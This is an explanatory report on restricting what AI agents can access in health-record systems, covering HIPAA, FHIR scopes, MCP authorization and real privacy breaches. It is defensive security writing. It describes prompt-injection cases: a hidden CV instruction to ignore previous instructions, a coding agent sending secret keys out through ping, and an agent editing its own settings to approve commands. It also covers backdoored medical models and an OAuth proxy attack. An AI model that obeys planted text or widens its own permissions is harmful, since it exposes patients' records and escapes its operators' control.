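# Least-privilege access control for AI agents that handle health data, and what it cannot stop

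## Agents, patient records and the idea of least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should have only the access a task needs. Health care already has a version of this rule for people, the "minimum necessary" standard in US privacy law. The rule is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out, and some agents can open, summarize and change patient records. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies found by October 2025, including work on agents that write database queries over patient records and agents that piece together a patient's history from years of notes. Most of the research used benchmarks and controlled tests. An agent in a working clinic needs real credentials, and someone has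 to decide what those credentials give it access to.

### How an agent works

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or look up a patient by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how a surrounding program carries out such actions for the model, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. The program first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the function is a command shell and the argument is a command to print a file. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of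 calls, until the model gives a final answer.

The model never accesses the record system directly. It writes requests, which ordinary code either carries out or rejects, so a hospital can add a check before a request reaches the records.

The loop puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the instructions, so a document fetched at one step can influence the request at the next. Codex labels each item in its prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The role indicates how much weight the model should give the item, but it does not stop the model from acting on it.

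### Patient records and the software that reaches them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital successor to a patient's paper chart, and the term also covers the system a hospital or clinic uses to keep such records. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, from the US government's health IT office, describes the record as a history over time that includes diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and physicians' notes. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* that 99% of US hospitals and 91% of US physicians had adopted certified EHRs in 2024.

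Other software commonly accesses an EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format and web interface that the standards organization HL7 maintains. FHIR divides the record into units called resources, such as one for the patient, one for each prescription and one for each observation. The current release has 157 resource types. A resource normally has its own web address, and a program reads, creates, updates or deletes it by sending the matching kind of web request. A program that searches for prescriptions can add the criterion "patient=347" to get only those of patient 347, but if it leaves the criterion out, it requests every patient's prescriptions.

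FHIR is therefore fine-grained enough to express a rule such as "this patient's laboratory results, read only". Whether the rule holds depends on what the server checks and on the token sent with the request. The token is a credential whose scopes list what it permits.

Between the agent and an interface like FHIR there is often one more layer, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications discover and call tools. The Model Context Protocol's architecture has three parts:

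- The host is the application that the user runs. It keeps the conversation, passes text to and from the model, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy.
- A server is a program that offers tools or data. One server might wrap a clinic's FHIR interface and another its outgoing mail.
- A client is a connector inside the host. The host creates a separate client for each server.

When the model writes a tool call, the host passes it to the right client, the client sends it to its server, the server carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. Servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

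MCP is very widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released a new version of the standard in July. That version made every request self-contained and copied the tool's name into a web header, so a gateway between client and server can authorize the call without opening the message. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only the header can distinguish a search from a deletion but cannot determine which patient the call concerns.

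Servers also have only limited separation. They have no access to one another, but all their results go into the host's prompt, where a sentence from the mail server may appear a few lines above the model's next request to the record server. The host also doesn't necessarily restrict what a server does. Bolin points out that in Codex the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

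### The rule and its companions

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were writing about computers shared by many people, and their examples already included online medical information systems. Their main reason was to limit damage, because a faulty program cannot misuse access it does not have. Narrow access also leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege has been misused.

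Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the paper, and three of the others matter nearly as much for agents. One of these, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", is now usually called deny by default. The system denies all access except what is explicitly allowed. This makes an administrator's mistakes easier to notice, because someone who cannot work without a missing permission complains the same day, whereas a forgotten prohibition leaves a gap in security that nobody notices.

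Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. This requires a dependable way of identifying where each request comes from. It also makes saved approvals suspect, because a system that reuses one may still allow access after the clinic has withdrawn the permission.

Separation of privilege means that two people or programs must each agree before something happens, just as some bank deposit boxes need two keys to open. Deceiving only one of them is then not enough. Splitting a sensitive job between people in this way is also called separation of duties. One example is a clinician approving a letter that an agent has drafted, provided the clinician reads it.

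Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design breaks one, someone should examine it more closely.

### Why an agent strains the rule

Giving a program only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" requires somebody to say what the job is before the program runs. For a phone app, this is roughly possible. The developer picks permissions from a fixed list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that none of this holds for an agent. An agent has no fixed code to read, only a request in ordinary language and whatever steps the model comes up with.

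Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs, to report that the work is done. Nobody could write the right permissions before knowing the task, but they are then easy to state. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The software could wipe the agent's context and work out new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, the new permissions depend on a prompt that already contains text from strangers. Issue 745 may also turn out to depend on another issue, which a good assistant would read even though the user never mentioned it.

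An agent's ability to change its plan because of something it has read is useful, but it also makes possible the best-known attack on agents, prompt injection. The attacker plants text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts what comes next from a prompt that is one run of text. David C thinks it quite possible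 that no one will ever fully fix this weakness.

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't provide the guarantee a security engineer wants. Christodorescu and colleagues write that a check that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to ignore its restrictions, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or teaching material. In prompt injection, in the sense that matters most for agents, someone other than the user writes the instructions, and that person may have no access to the system. Some writers also call it "direct" prompt injection when the user types the overriding instruction.

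The third term, "confused deputy", is older than language models. It means a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Each part of the system had worked as intended, but the compiler held authority from both its owner and its user and had no way to indicate which it was using.

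Hardy's solution was to give the program a capability, a single object that both names a file and permits its use, so that the user's authority and the owner's never mix. David C doubts that an equally clean solution exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". If he is right, the practical approach is to use safeguards in ordinary code to limit what the confused program can do.

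Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven documented attacks on agents and similar tools. By their account, six involved a breach of least privilege, and all eleven involved a breach of secure information flow, in which text from an unknown source steered the software or private data went somewhere it should not have gone. In one of the six, the coding agent Claude Code could run "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking its user. Planted text got the agent to read secret keys from a file and send them out as part of the address to be looked up. This was possible because the permission to run ping covered any address, a risk that is easy to miss when reading a list of permitted commands.

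### An invented example: the referral agent

In an invented case, a family doctor at a small clinic decides that a patient should see a kidney specialist and asks the clinic's referral agent to arrange it. The agent must read the patient's problem list, laboratory results and latest note, draft a letter, and send it to the specialist the doctor named.

The quickest way to set this up is to let the agent use the doctor's login. *Electronic Health Records*, also from the US health IT office, lists what such a record typically holds, and most of it is irrelevant to the letter.

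| | Access the referral needs | Access under the doctor's full login |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | This patient | Every patient whose record the doctor can open |
| Reading | Problem list, laboratory results, latest note, and the name and date of birth for the letter | All of that, plus older notes, medications, allergies, vital signs, immunizations, radiology images and billing data |
| Writing | One draft letter | Notes, orders, prescriptions, the problem list |
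| Sending | One letter to one specialist | Messages to anyone the clinic's system can reach |
| Duration | Until the letter has gone | As long as the login lasts |

The middle column is open to debate. A kidney specialist would probably want the medication list, and the latest note might mention a drug reaction that would prompt a careful reader to check the allergies. Someone has to decide whether the agent may open these records too, preferably before it reads the note.

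Narrow access also does not remove the conflict between reading outside text and sending information within the same task. David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The latest note may well include text pasted from another hospital's letter. Under a strict reading of the rule, an agent that has read that note should no longer be able to send anything, even though its task requires it to.

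### Four attackers

The clinic has four kinds of people to worry about, and they start from very different positions.

An outsider without an account at the clinic can plant instructions in text that the agent will later read. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, identify imported clinical notes and external documents as places where such instructions could appear. If the referral agent runs under the doctor's login, a planted instruction could make it open other patients' records. With only the access in the middle column, the agent could not open them. The instruction could still make it omit or misstate a laboratory result in the letter, because writing the letter is the agent's job. Security specialists would call this an in-scope attack, meaning one that uses only permissions the agent was right to have.

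Another risk is a user, perhaps a receptionist or a patient using a chatbot, who tries to talk the model into giving them more access than their login allows. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a poorly secured system to ignore its instructions and list all patients diagnosed with HIV. The user may succeed by persisting if the only obstacle is an instruction in the prompt, but arguing with the model won't help if the record server rejects the query.

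Someone using a doctor's stolen account has the correct password, and their requests look like the doctor's. Doctors can also misuse their own accounts, for example by opening a neighbor's record out of curiosity. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Least privilege limits what either person can take to what the account can reach, but it cannot distinguish a good reason for opening a record from a bad one.

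The last attacker controls the agent's own code, meaning the model, the host program or the settings that govern them. Goh and colleagues describe openly available models altered to carry false medical information with no change in their benchmark scores, and they cite research by Anthropic in which hidden behaviors survived standard safety training. An outsider can sometimes gain this control too. One attack collected by Christodorescu and colleagues targeted Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. Planted text made the agent add commands to the list it could run without approval, which let the attacker run code on the programmer's machine. If the referral agent had been open to the same attack, the attacker could have changed any limit in the agent's settings, leaving the clinic with only the limits that the record server and the network enforced independently.

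## How hospitals decide who may see a record

The referral agent's doctor can open many more charts than the referral requires, mostly because of how hospitals apply privacy law to their own staff. In the United States, that law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers who may use and share protected health information (PHI), or health information tied to an identifiable person. Its Security Rule covers the computer systems that hold PHI. Both rules apply to hospitals, clinics, insurers and the outside companies that handle PHI for them.

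### The minimum necessary standard

Section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule contains the minimum necessary standard, and section 164.514(d) sets out how to meet it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the rules, explains the basic idea in *Minimum Necessary Requirement*: an organization should not use or disclose protected health information (PHI) that it does not need for a particular purpose or function.

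Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's guide, lists exceptions to the standard, including disclosures that the law requires, disclosures to the patient or with the patient's authorization, and disclosures to HHS for enforcement. The most important exception in daily medicine covers disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment.

HIPAA distinguishes disclosing information outside an organization from using it inside. According to HHS's *FAQ 208*, the treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard covers only disclosures between providers and requests for them. The standard still applies when a hospital's own staff read a chart to treat someone, but the hospital has "substantial discretion" in how it complies and may adopt role-based policies that open entire medical records to the people who treat patients.

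A hospital decides in advance which kinds of staff need which kinds of information, so nobody has to judge whether a particular nurse needs a particular chart on a given night. HHS's *Minimum Necessary* calls for "reasonable efforts" to limit access to staff whose roles require it.

HHS allows a similar shortcut for information that leaves the organization. Routine disclosures can follow a standard protocol, and only unusual ones need individual review. If the request comes from another organization bound by HIPAA, the sender may assume it covers only the minimum necessary information, as long as that assumption is reasonable.

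For an agent, the same chart can fall under different rules from one step to the next:

| What the agent does | Does minimum necessary apply? |
|---|---|
| Reads the chart inside the clinic to prepare a referral | Yes, but a role policy may open the whole record |
| Sends the letter to the kidney specialist | No, this is a disclosure for treatment |
| Sends supporting notes to an insurer to get a visit paid for | Yes, through a standard protocol if the request is routine |
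| Gives the patient a copy | No |

The HIPAA standard restricts the referral agent's two main steps the least. A clinic could give the agent its doctor's full view of every chart and probably still comply, if its role policy allowed the doctor that view. Compliance with HIPAA is therefore weak evidence that an agent has least privilege. The protocols for routine disclosures are a better model, because a clinic could write one for each kind of job, such as one that limits a kidney referral to four specified items, and enforce it with ordinary code.

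In 2016, HHS's advisory committee on health statistics, NCVHS, recommended keeping the treatment exception to the minimum necessary standard unchanged, but wanted organizations to adopt criteria and a procedure for judging requests. In 2021, HHS proposed a further exception for care coordination, as Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes. HHS published the final rule on November 19, 2026, and organizations have until July 19, 2027 to comply. The rule expressly permits hospitals to share PHI with social services agencies and community organizations to coordinate an individual patient's care, but Hellman (2026), in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, notes that these disclosures remain subject to the minimum necessary standard. An agent that arranges a patient's ride to dialysis through a charity would therefore have to leave out most of the chart.

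The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar principle called data minimisation. Article 5 says that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The principle has no exemption for treatment, so a hospital that sends a chart to a specialist must be able to justify what it sent. Health data is also a special category that organizations may process only on listed grounds, including care by professionals bound to secrecy. Article 25 extends minimisation to default settings, including who can access the data and how long the organization keeps it. On paper, this is closer to least privilege than HIPAA is, because the test depends on the purpose rather than a job title. A hospital still has to turn the principle into permissions in a record system, where it faces the same practical difficulties as an American hospital.

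### What the law requires of the software

eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the government's online text of this part of the Security Rule, is less than a page long. Only "persons or software programs" that have access rights may get into systems that hold electronic PHI. Each user needs a unique name or number, so that the hospital can track who did what. The hospital must have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency, must record and examine activity in its systems, and must verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be. Automatic logoff and encryption are "addressable", which means that an organization may use an alternative, or neither, if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable.

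The words "or software programs" mean that a hospital can give an agent its own access rights. The rule doesn't specify how narrow those rights should be. HHS originally proposed requiring access controls based on context, role or user, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, but the current text mentions none of the three.

A stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule has stalled. HHS proposed it on January 6, 2025, and received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. HHS had planned to finish by May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda now lists the rule as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027. The proposal would require encryption. The EHR Association, which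 represents the companies that make record systems, worries in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the draft would require "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Until HHS finishes, hospitals that set up agents do so under the existing rule.

### Roles, attributes and breaking the glass

Most hospital systems start with role-based access control. An administrator assigns each person to a role, such as ward nurse or billing clerk, and each role has a fixed set of permissions. This is easy to manage, since a new nurse needs only one assignment. But a role doesn't specify which patients the person is treating. An emergency physician may have to treat any patient who arrives, so that role usually gives access to every chart.

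Attribute-based access control can be narrower because it checks facts about the user, the record and the situation at the moment of the request. A rule might let a nurse read a chart only if the patient is on that nurse's ward and the nurse is on shift. Such a rule depends on accurate, current data. If a patient has moved to a new ward but nobody has entered the transfer, the system refuses the nurse who is now caring for the patient.

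Saltzer and Schroeder favored denying access by default partly because someone who lacks a permission will complain the same day. In a hospital, that complaint may come too late, because a doctor who cannot see that a patient takes a blood thinner may order something dangerous. An unnecessary look at a chart usually does less harm, and fewer people notice that harm. Hospitals therefore tend to grant access broadly and rely on checking the logs afterwards.

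Hospitals that restrict access normally add an emergency override, known as break-glass access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. A clinician who is denied access can open the record anyway, often after giving a reason, and the system logs the override. This safeguard works if overrides are rare enough for someone to read the log.

### What access logs show

Overrides of access controls may not be rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that made heavy use of overrides. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Once staff use an override as part of ordinary work, a logged override no longer indicates that anything unusual happened.

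*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis from 2006, simulated a large hospital with role-based access and concluded that auditing every override was unfeasible. Even checking a few percent would be a very large job. The thesis compared roles with "decision-based" access, in which a decision about a patient's care opens the record to the people who carry it out, and predicted that this would probably reduce the problem and save staff time. A simulation is weaker evidence than data from a working hospital, and record systems have changed a lot since then. Still, decision-based access is close to what the referral agent needs, since the doctor's decision to refer identifies the patient, the task and the recipient.

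Broad access also makes snooping easy. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the Canadian province's privacy regulator, publishes decisions on such cases, and several involve physicians with valid accounts. A presentation by the Commissioner (2024) describes one hospital physician who opened more than 3,900 patients' charts without authorization. *PHIPA Decision 260* (2024) found that the hospital had breached its own duties on information practices and security. The hospital responded with new training, confidentiality agreements and policies.

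*PHIPA Decision 298* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes a physician at one of several hospitals that shared a record system. The physician searched the system for newborn boys, then contacted their parents to offer circumcisions at a private clinic. Patients complained, the hospital investigated, and the regulator imposed the first monetary penalties under the province's health privacy law, according to Mondaq's *First Monetary Penalties Issued Under Ontario's Health Privacy Law*. A complaint, this time from a staff member, also exposed the physician in the commissioner's *PHIPA Decision 325* (2026), who had opened three patients' records.

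These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't be used to estimate how often snooping happens. They do show that detection can depend heavily on a person noticing something. In another case before the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, a hospital clerk admitted to looking at records without authorization, but the hospital could not find any unauthorized access in its audit results. It later suggested that the clerk's access may have been appropriate. A log can record which account opened which chart and when, but it rarely records why, and someone with a broad role has a plausible reason to open almost any chart.

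### When an agent logs in as a doctor

Hospitals appear to be giving agents this kind of access already. Imprivata, which sells identity and access products, commissioned a survey of 250 US health leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, and published it in September 2026. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of the organizations run agents under a clinician's delegated identity. Another 46% use both delegated identities and service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. Only 16% use service accounts alone.

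The survey's best-known figure is that 72% of the leaders said AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval. Brinsa adds "at least occasionally", so the figure does not mean that 72% of deployments are unapproved. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 28% of organizations have agents in production and another 44% are testing them. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the ones on identity, which add up to 97%. If both are shares of all 250, some of the answers about logins must describe plans.

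Brinsa also points out that the report ends with a product pitch and does not explain how the survey firm recruited people, how many declined or exactly what it asked. The numbers are best read as a rough sign that shared logins are common. About 86% of the same leaders were fairly confident that they could fully control what their agents do, though only 17% thought existing identity systems would work without adaptation.

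Doctors have wide access to records because any patient might turn up in an emergency. An agent that inherits a doctor's login gets the same access, even if it only drafts referral letters and never deals with emergencies. It can also open records much faster than a doctor can. At one request per second, it could open 3,900 charts in 65 minutes.

Training, professional duty and the risk of losing their job or hospital privileges keep most clinicians from misusing broad access. These restraints don't stop an agent that has mistaken a planted sentence for an instruction. The access log is also less useful if the agent uses the doctor's account and the system adds no other label, because an investigator can't tell whether the doctor or the agent opened a chart. This defeats much of the purpose of giving each user a unique ID.

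An agent with the doctor's full login might be able to use the break-glass override, and a language model can write a convincing reason for opening any record. It would be safer to leave the override out of the agent's permissions. When the system refuses a request, the agent can stop and ask the doctor, who can decide whether to break the glass. For a referral letter, the delay would rarely matter.

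Giving the agent a service account does not solve the problem by itself. If one account serves every doctor in a clinic, it may be able to open every patient's chart. A receptionist could then ask the agent for a chart that the receptionist's own login would not open, which would be another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A separate identity helps the clinic log what the agent does, but the clinic still has to narrow the agent's permissions and tie each request to the person who made it. Speaking to Bettelheim, Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, proposed similar limits, with credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time.

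### The note-taker that joined hospital rounds

An agent can also inherit access that its user should have lost. On September 23, 2024, Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that an Ontario hospital had never approved, recorded a video meeting in which the hospital's physicians discussed liver patients. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, traces the recording to the account of a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

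A physician had joined the meeting group for hospital rounds with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organizer never removed that address from the invitation. Fifteen months after leaving the hospital, the physician installed Otter, an AI transcription tool, on a personal device. Otter found the invitation in the physician's calendar and joined the meeting without notice. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician had not attended these rounds since leaving.

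Afterwards the tool emailed the people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript. The meeting had covered seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment details. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but got no reply. The regulator thought the hospital should have asked Otter directly.

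The tool could do far less than a referral agent, but its ability to listen and send email was enough. Tighter permissions in the record system would not have helped, because the tool never accessed that system. It used an invitation that still worked, and no one attacked or tricked it.

The hospital has since updated its training and policies and set up a firewall that blocks such tools for people on its premises. The firewall might not have stopped this recording, since the account and the device belonged to someone who no longer worked there. Two of the regulator's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is an audit to make sure that all access, including calendar invitations, ends as soon as someone leaves. The other is a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, where the host admits each participant by hand, though the host would still have to notice if one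 of them was software.

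## How an agent receives its access through MCP and health-record interfaces

A clinic that doesn't want its referral agent to log in as the doctor usually gives it access through OAuth, a web standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. The program receives a token instead of the user's password. A referral agent that works through MCP often needs two tokens. The agent uses one to access the MCP server that provides the record tools, and the server uses the other to access the record system. Each token has its own scopes, so narrowing one token's scopes does not narrow the other's.

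### From a refused request to a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification released on July 28, 2026, sets out how an agent gets its token for an MCP server. In the clinic, the steps would be these:

1. The client in the agent's host application sends a request to the MCP server without a token. The server refuses it with the web error code 401, "unauthorized". The refusal gives an address where the client can look up how to get access, and it should also list the scopes that the request needs.
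2. At that address, the client finds the location of the authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The client looks up how to contact it and obtains a client ID, which identifies the application rather than the doctor.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the doctor's browser. Its request specifies the scopes it wants and the one MCP server where it will use the token. The doctor signs in and approves.
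4. The browser returns to the client with a single-use code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client must also supply a secret that it generated before step 3, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
5. The client sends its original request again with the token attached, as it must with every later request. The server checks that the token is current and intended for this server, and that its scopes cover the request.
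6. If the scopes fall short, the server should reply with error code 403, "forbidden", and list the scopes needed. The client can then go back to the authorization server for a token with more scopes, a process known as step-up authorization.

The model takes no part in these checks, so planted text cannot make the server accept a token for access it doesn't cover. Such text could still lead the model to call a tool that needs more access, which might bring up a new consent page for a busy doctor.

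Step-up also tends to enlarge an agent's access over time. When the client asks for a new token, it should request all the scopes it requested before plus the new ones, so it does not lose permissions it needs for other work. If the referral agent needs the medication list once, its later tokens will also cover the list unless the host asks for a narrower token. The host could start each referral with a fresh, minimal token, but this would require more trips to the consent page.

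An agent's first token can be too broad as well. If the server refuses a request without listing any scopes, the client requests every scope the server publishes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose client lacks the specialized knowledge to choose scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide. This works only if servers publish a short list, and the guide lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

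### Why a token should work at only one server

Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it. Suppose the referral agent also connects to a scheduling server that an outside company runs. If the clinic's record server accepted tokens meant for the scheduling server, the company or anyone who broke into its systems could use the tokens it receives to read charts. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires every MCP server to reject tokens intended for another service.

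The rules also forbid "token passthrough", in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to the system behind it. If the record system accepted that token, the client could connect to the record system directly and bypass any limits the MCP server applies, such as a cap on requests. The record system could also log requests under the wrong program. If the MCP server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token could take data out through the server.

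The MCP server must obtain its own token for the record system. This keeps the two connections separate, but the record system never receives the agent's token. If the clinic has given the MCP server a token for all patients, only the server's own code enforces the agent's narrow scopes, and one missing check in that code could expose every chart.

An MCP server that passes requests to another company's service can also become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The Model Context Protocol project describes an attack on proxies that use one fixed client ID at the outside service but let any new client register with the proxy itself. A doctor connects an agent through the proxy and approves it on the outside service's consent page, and the service stores a cookie in the doctor's browser to remember the approval.

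An attacker then registers a client with the proxy, gives their own web address as the place to send codes, and sends the doctor a link. When the doctor clicks it, the outside service recognizes the proxy's client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can act as the doctor.

This attack doesn't require planted instructions or a mistake by a language model. To prevent it, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the outside service. The page must list the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the result. This protection still depends on the doctor noticing that the address is unfamiliar.

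### What changed in July 2026

When the Model Context Protocol project announced the revision, it listed six changes that harden authorization. The most important one addresses "mix-up" attacks. An agent's client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client send the attacker a code that a legitimate server issued. The client must now compare the issuer named in each response with the one it expected, and stop if they differ. However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their names, and the check gives no protection if a legitimate server leaves its name out.

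Clients must also keep the credentials they get from each authorization server separate and never reuse them at another. The other four changes are smaller and clarify how scopes accumulate during step-up, how to request the refresh tokens that let a client renew its access, how a client declares its application type, and where it looks up an authorization server.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also lists dynamic registration as deprecated. This feature lets an unknown client register itself, as the attacker does in the proxy attack, and remains available for older systems. The preferred replacement is a web page that describes the client. The page's address, which the client's developer controls, serves as the client ID. This proves who owns the page but not which program on the doctor's computer is using the ID.

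*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that none of this is new to people who manage login systems. The revision applies established OAuth practice to a setting where one client may connect to many servers run by different organizations. A hospital that already manages OAuth well can use the same staff and systems for MCP.

Hospitals may also want to avoid asking every doctor for consent. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an option in which an administrator approves a connection once and staff inherit it through their existing groups the first time they log in. This should make it easier to remove access when someone leaves, a step the Ontario hospital with the uninvited note-taker failed to take. But if those groups follow job roles, the agent's access will be as broad as the role's.

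### What MCP leaves out

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still let anyone who can reach it use its tools. The OAuth steps apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings. A record server on a doctor's laptop could therefore use a long-lived database password and never show a consent page.

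MCP also doesn't define what any scope means or which tools it covers, so each server's developer decides. An agent with a read-only token may still see a tool for deleting notes in the server's list, and since July that list no longer varies between connections. The server should refuse the call if the agent tries to use the tool. Someone has to add a separate measure to hide tools that an agent's role doesn't need.

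A request can have the correct scope and still not be legitimate. The Model Context Protocol project warns developers not to rely on a token's scopes without further checks on the server. For example, a scope for reading notes does not establish that a particular doctor may read a particular patient's notes. More detailed scopes already exist for health records.

### Scopes for patient records

HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines scopes for FHIR, the standard interface to health records. A scope such as `patient/Observation.rs` has three parts. The word before the slash sets the level, the next word is the type of resource, and the letters at the end are the permitted actions: create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). There are three levels:

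- `patient/` covers one patient. The scope does not identify the patient. The record system supplies the patient's ID along with the token, normally for the chart that was open when the doctor started the application.
- `user/` covers every patient and record that the current user can access.
- `system/` is for programs that run with no user present, such as a nightly export. The limits come from a policy that the organization sets in advance.

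A clinic that starts the referral agent from an open chart can therefore tie the agent's token to that patient. If the clinic runs the agent as a background job instead, the agent will probably need a system-level scope, and the clinic will have to limit it to the right patient by other means.

A filter can narrow a scope further, for example to laboratory results. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, lists the filters that record systems must support to meet US certification requirements. They include filters for the problem list and laboratory results, both of which the referral agent needs. The table compares a narrow list of scopes for the referral with the single scope `user/*.cruds`, where the asterisk stands for every type of resource. The table shortens the filters.

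| What the agent does | Narrow scope | What `user/*.cruds` allows, within the doctor's own permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the name and date of birth | `patient/Patient.r` | Reading and changing these details for any patient |
| Reads the problem list | `patient/Condition.rs?category=problem-list-item` | Adding, changing and deleting diagnoses |
| Reads laboratory results | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | All other observations too, such as vital signs and social history |
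| Reads the latest note | `patient/DocumentReference.rs?category=clinical-note` | Reading, changing and deleting any document |
| Saves a draft letter | `patient/DocumentReference.c` | Creating any record, including prescriptions and orders |

The broad scope is much easier to write, and it never causes an error because someone forgot a permission. But as HL7 explains, an asterisk covers all types of data that the server offers now or adds later, so an application might gain access to genetic data years after the user approved the scope. Some applications also request `offline_access`, which lets them obtain new tokens after the user has logged off. The referral agent should finish within minutes, so it doesn't need `offline_access`.

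Some servers may not support the narrow list. HL7 requires the filters for problems and laboratory results but only recommends the one for clinical notes. On a server without the notes filter, the agent would need access to all of the patient's documents. US Core also requires scopes only for reading and searching, so a server may not let the agent save its draft through FHIR. The agent would normally send the letter through a different server, with a separate token.

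US Core and MCP also differ on how many scopes a server should publish. US Core requires a FHIR server to publish every required scope for the data it supports, which comes to 24 types of resource and eight filters if it supports everything. MCP calls for a short list, because a client may request everything on it. A developer who wraps a FHIR server in MCP and copies its list of scopes could therefore lead agents to request far more access than they need. Users may not narrow the request on the consent page, since HL7 notes that they often choose "select all" when a page offers it.

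### What scopes cannot express

Even the narrow list gives the referral agent more access than the referral needs. The referral needs the latest note, but the scope covers every clinical note about the patient. The laboratory filter allows access to an HIV test as well as the kidney results. A record can also belong to several categories, and the filter lets it through if any one matches. Permission to create a document applies to any document, not only a draft referral.

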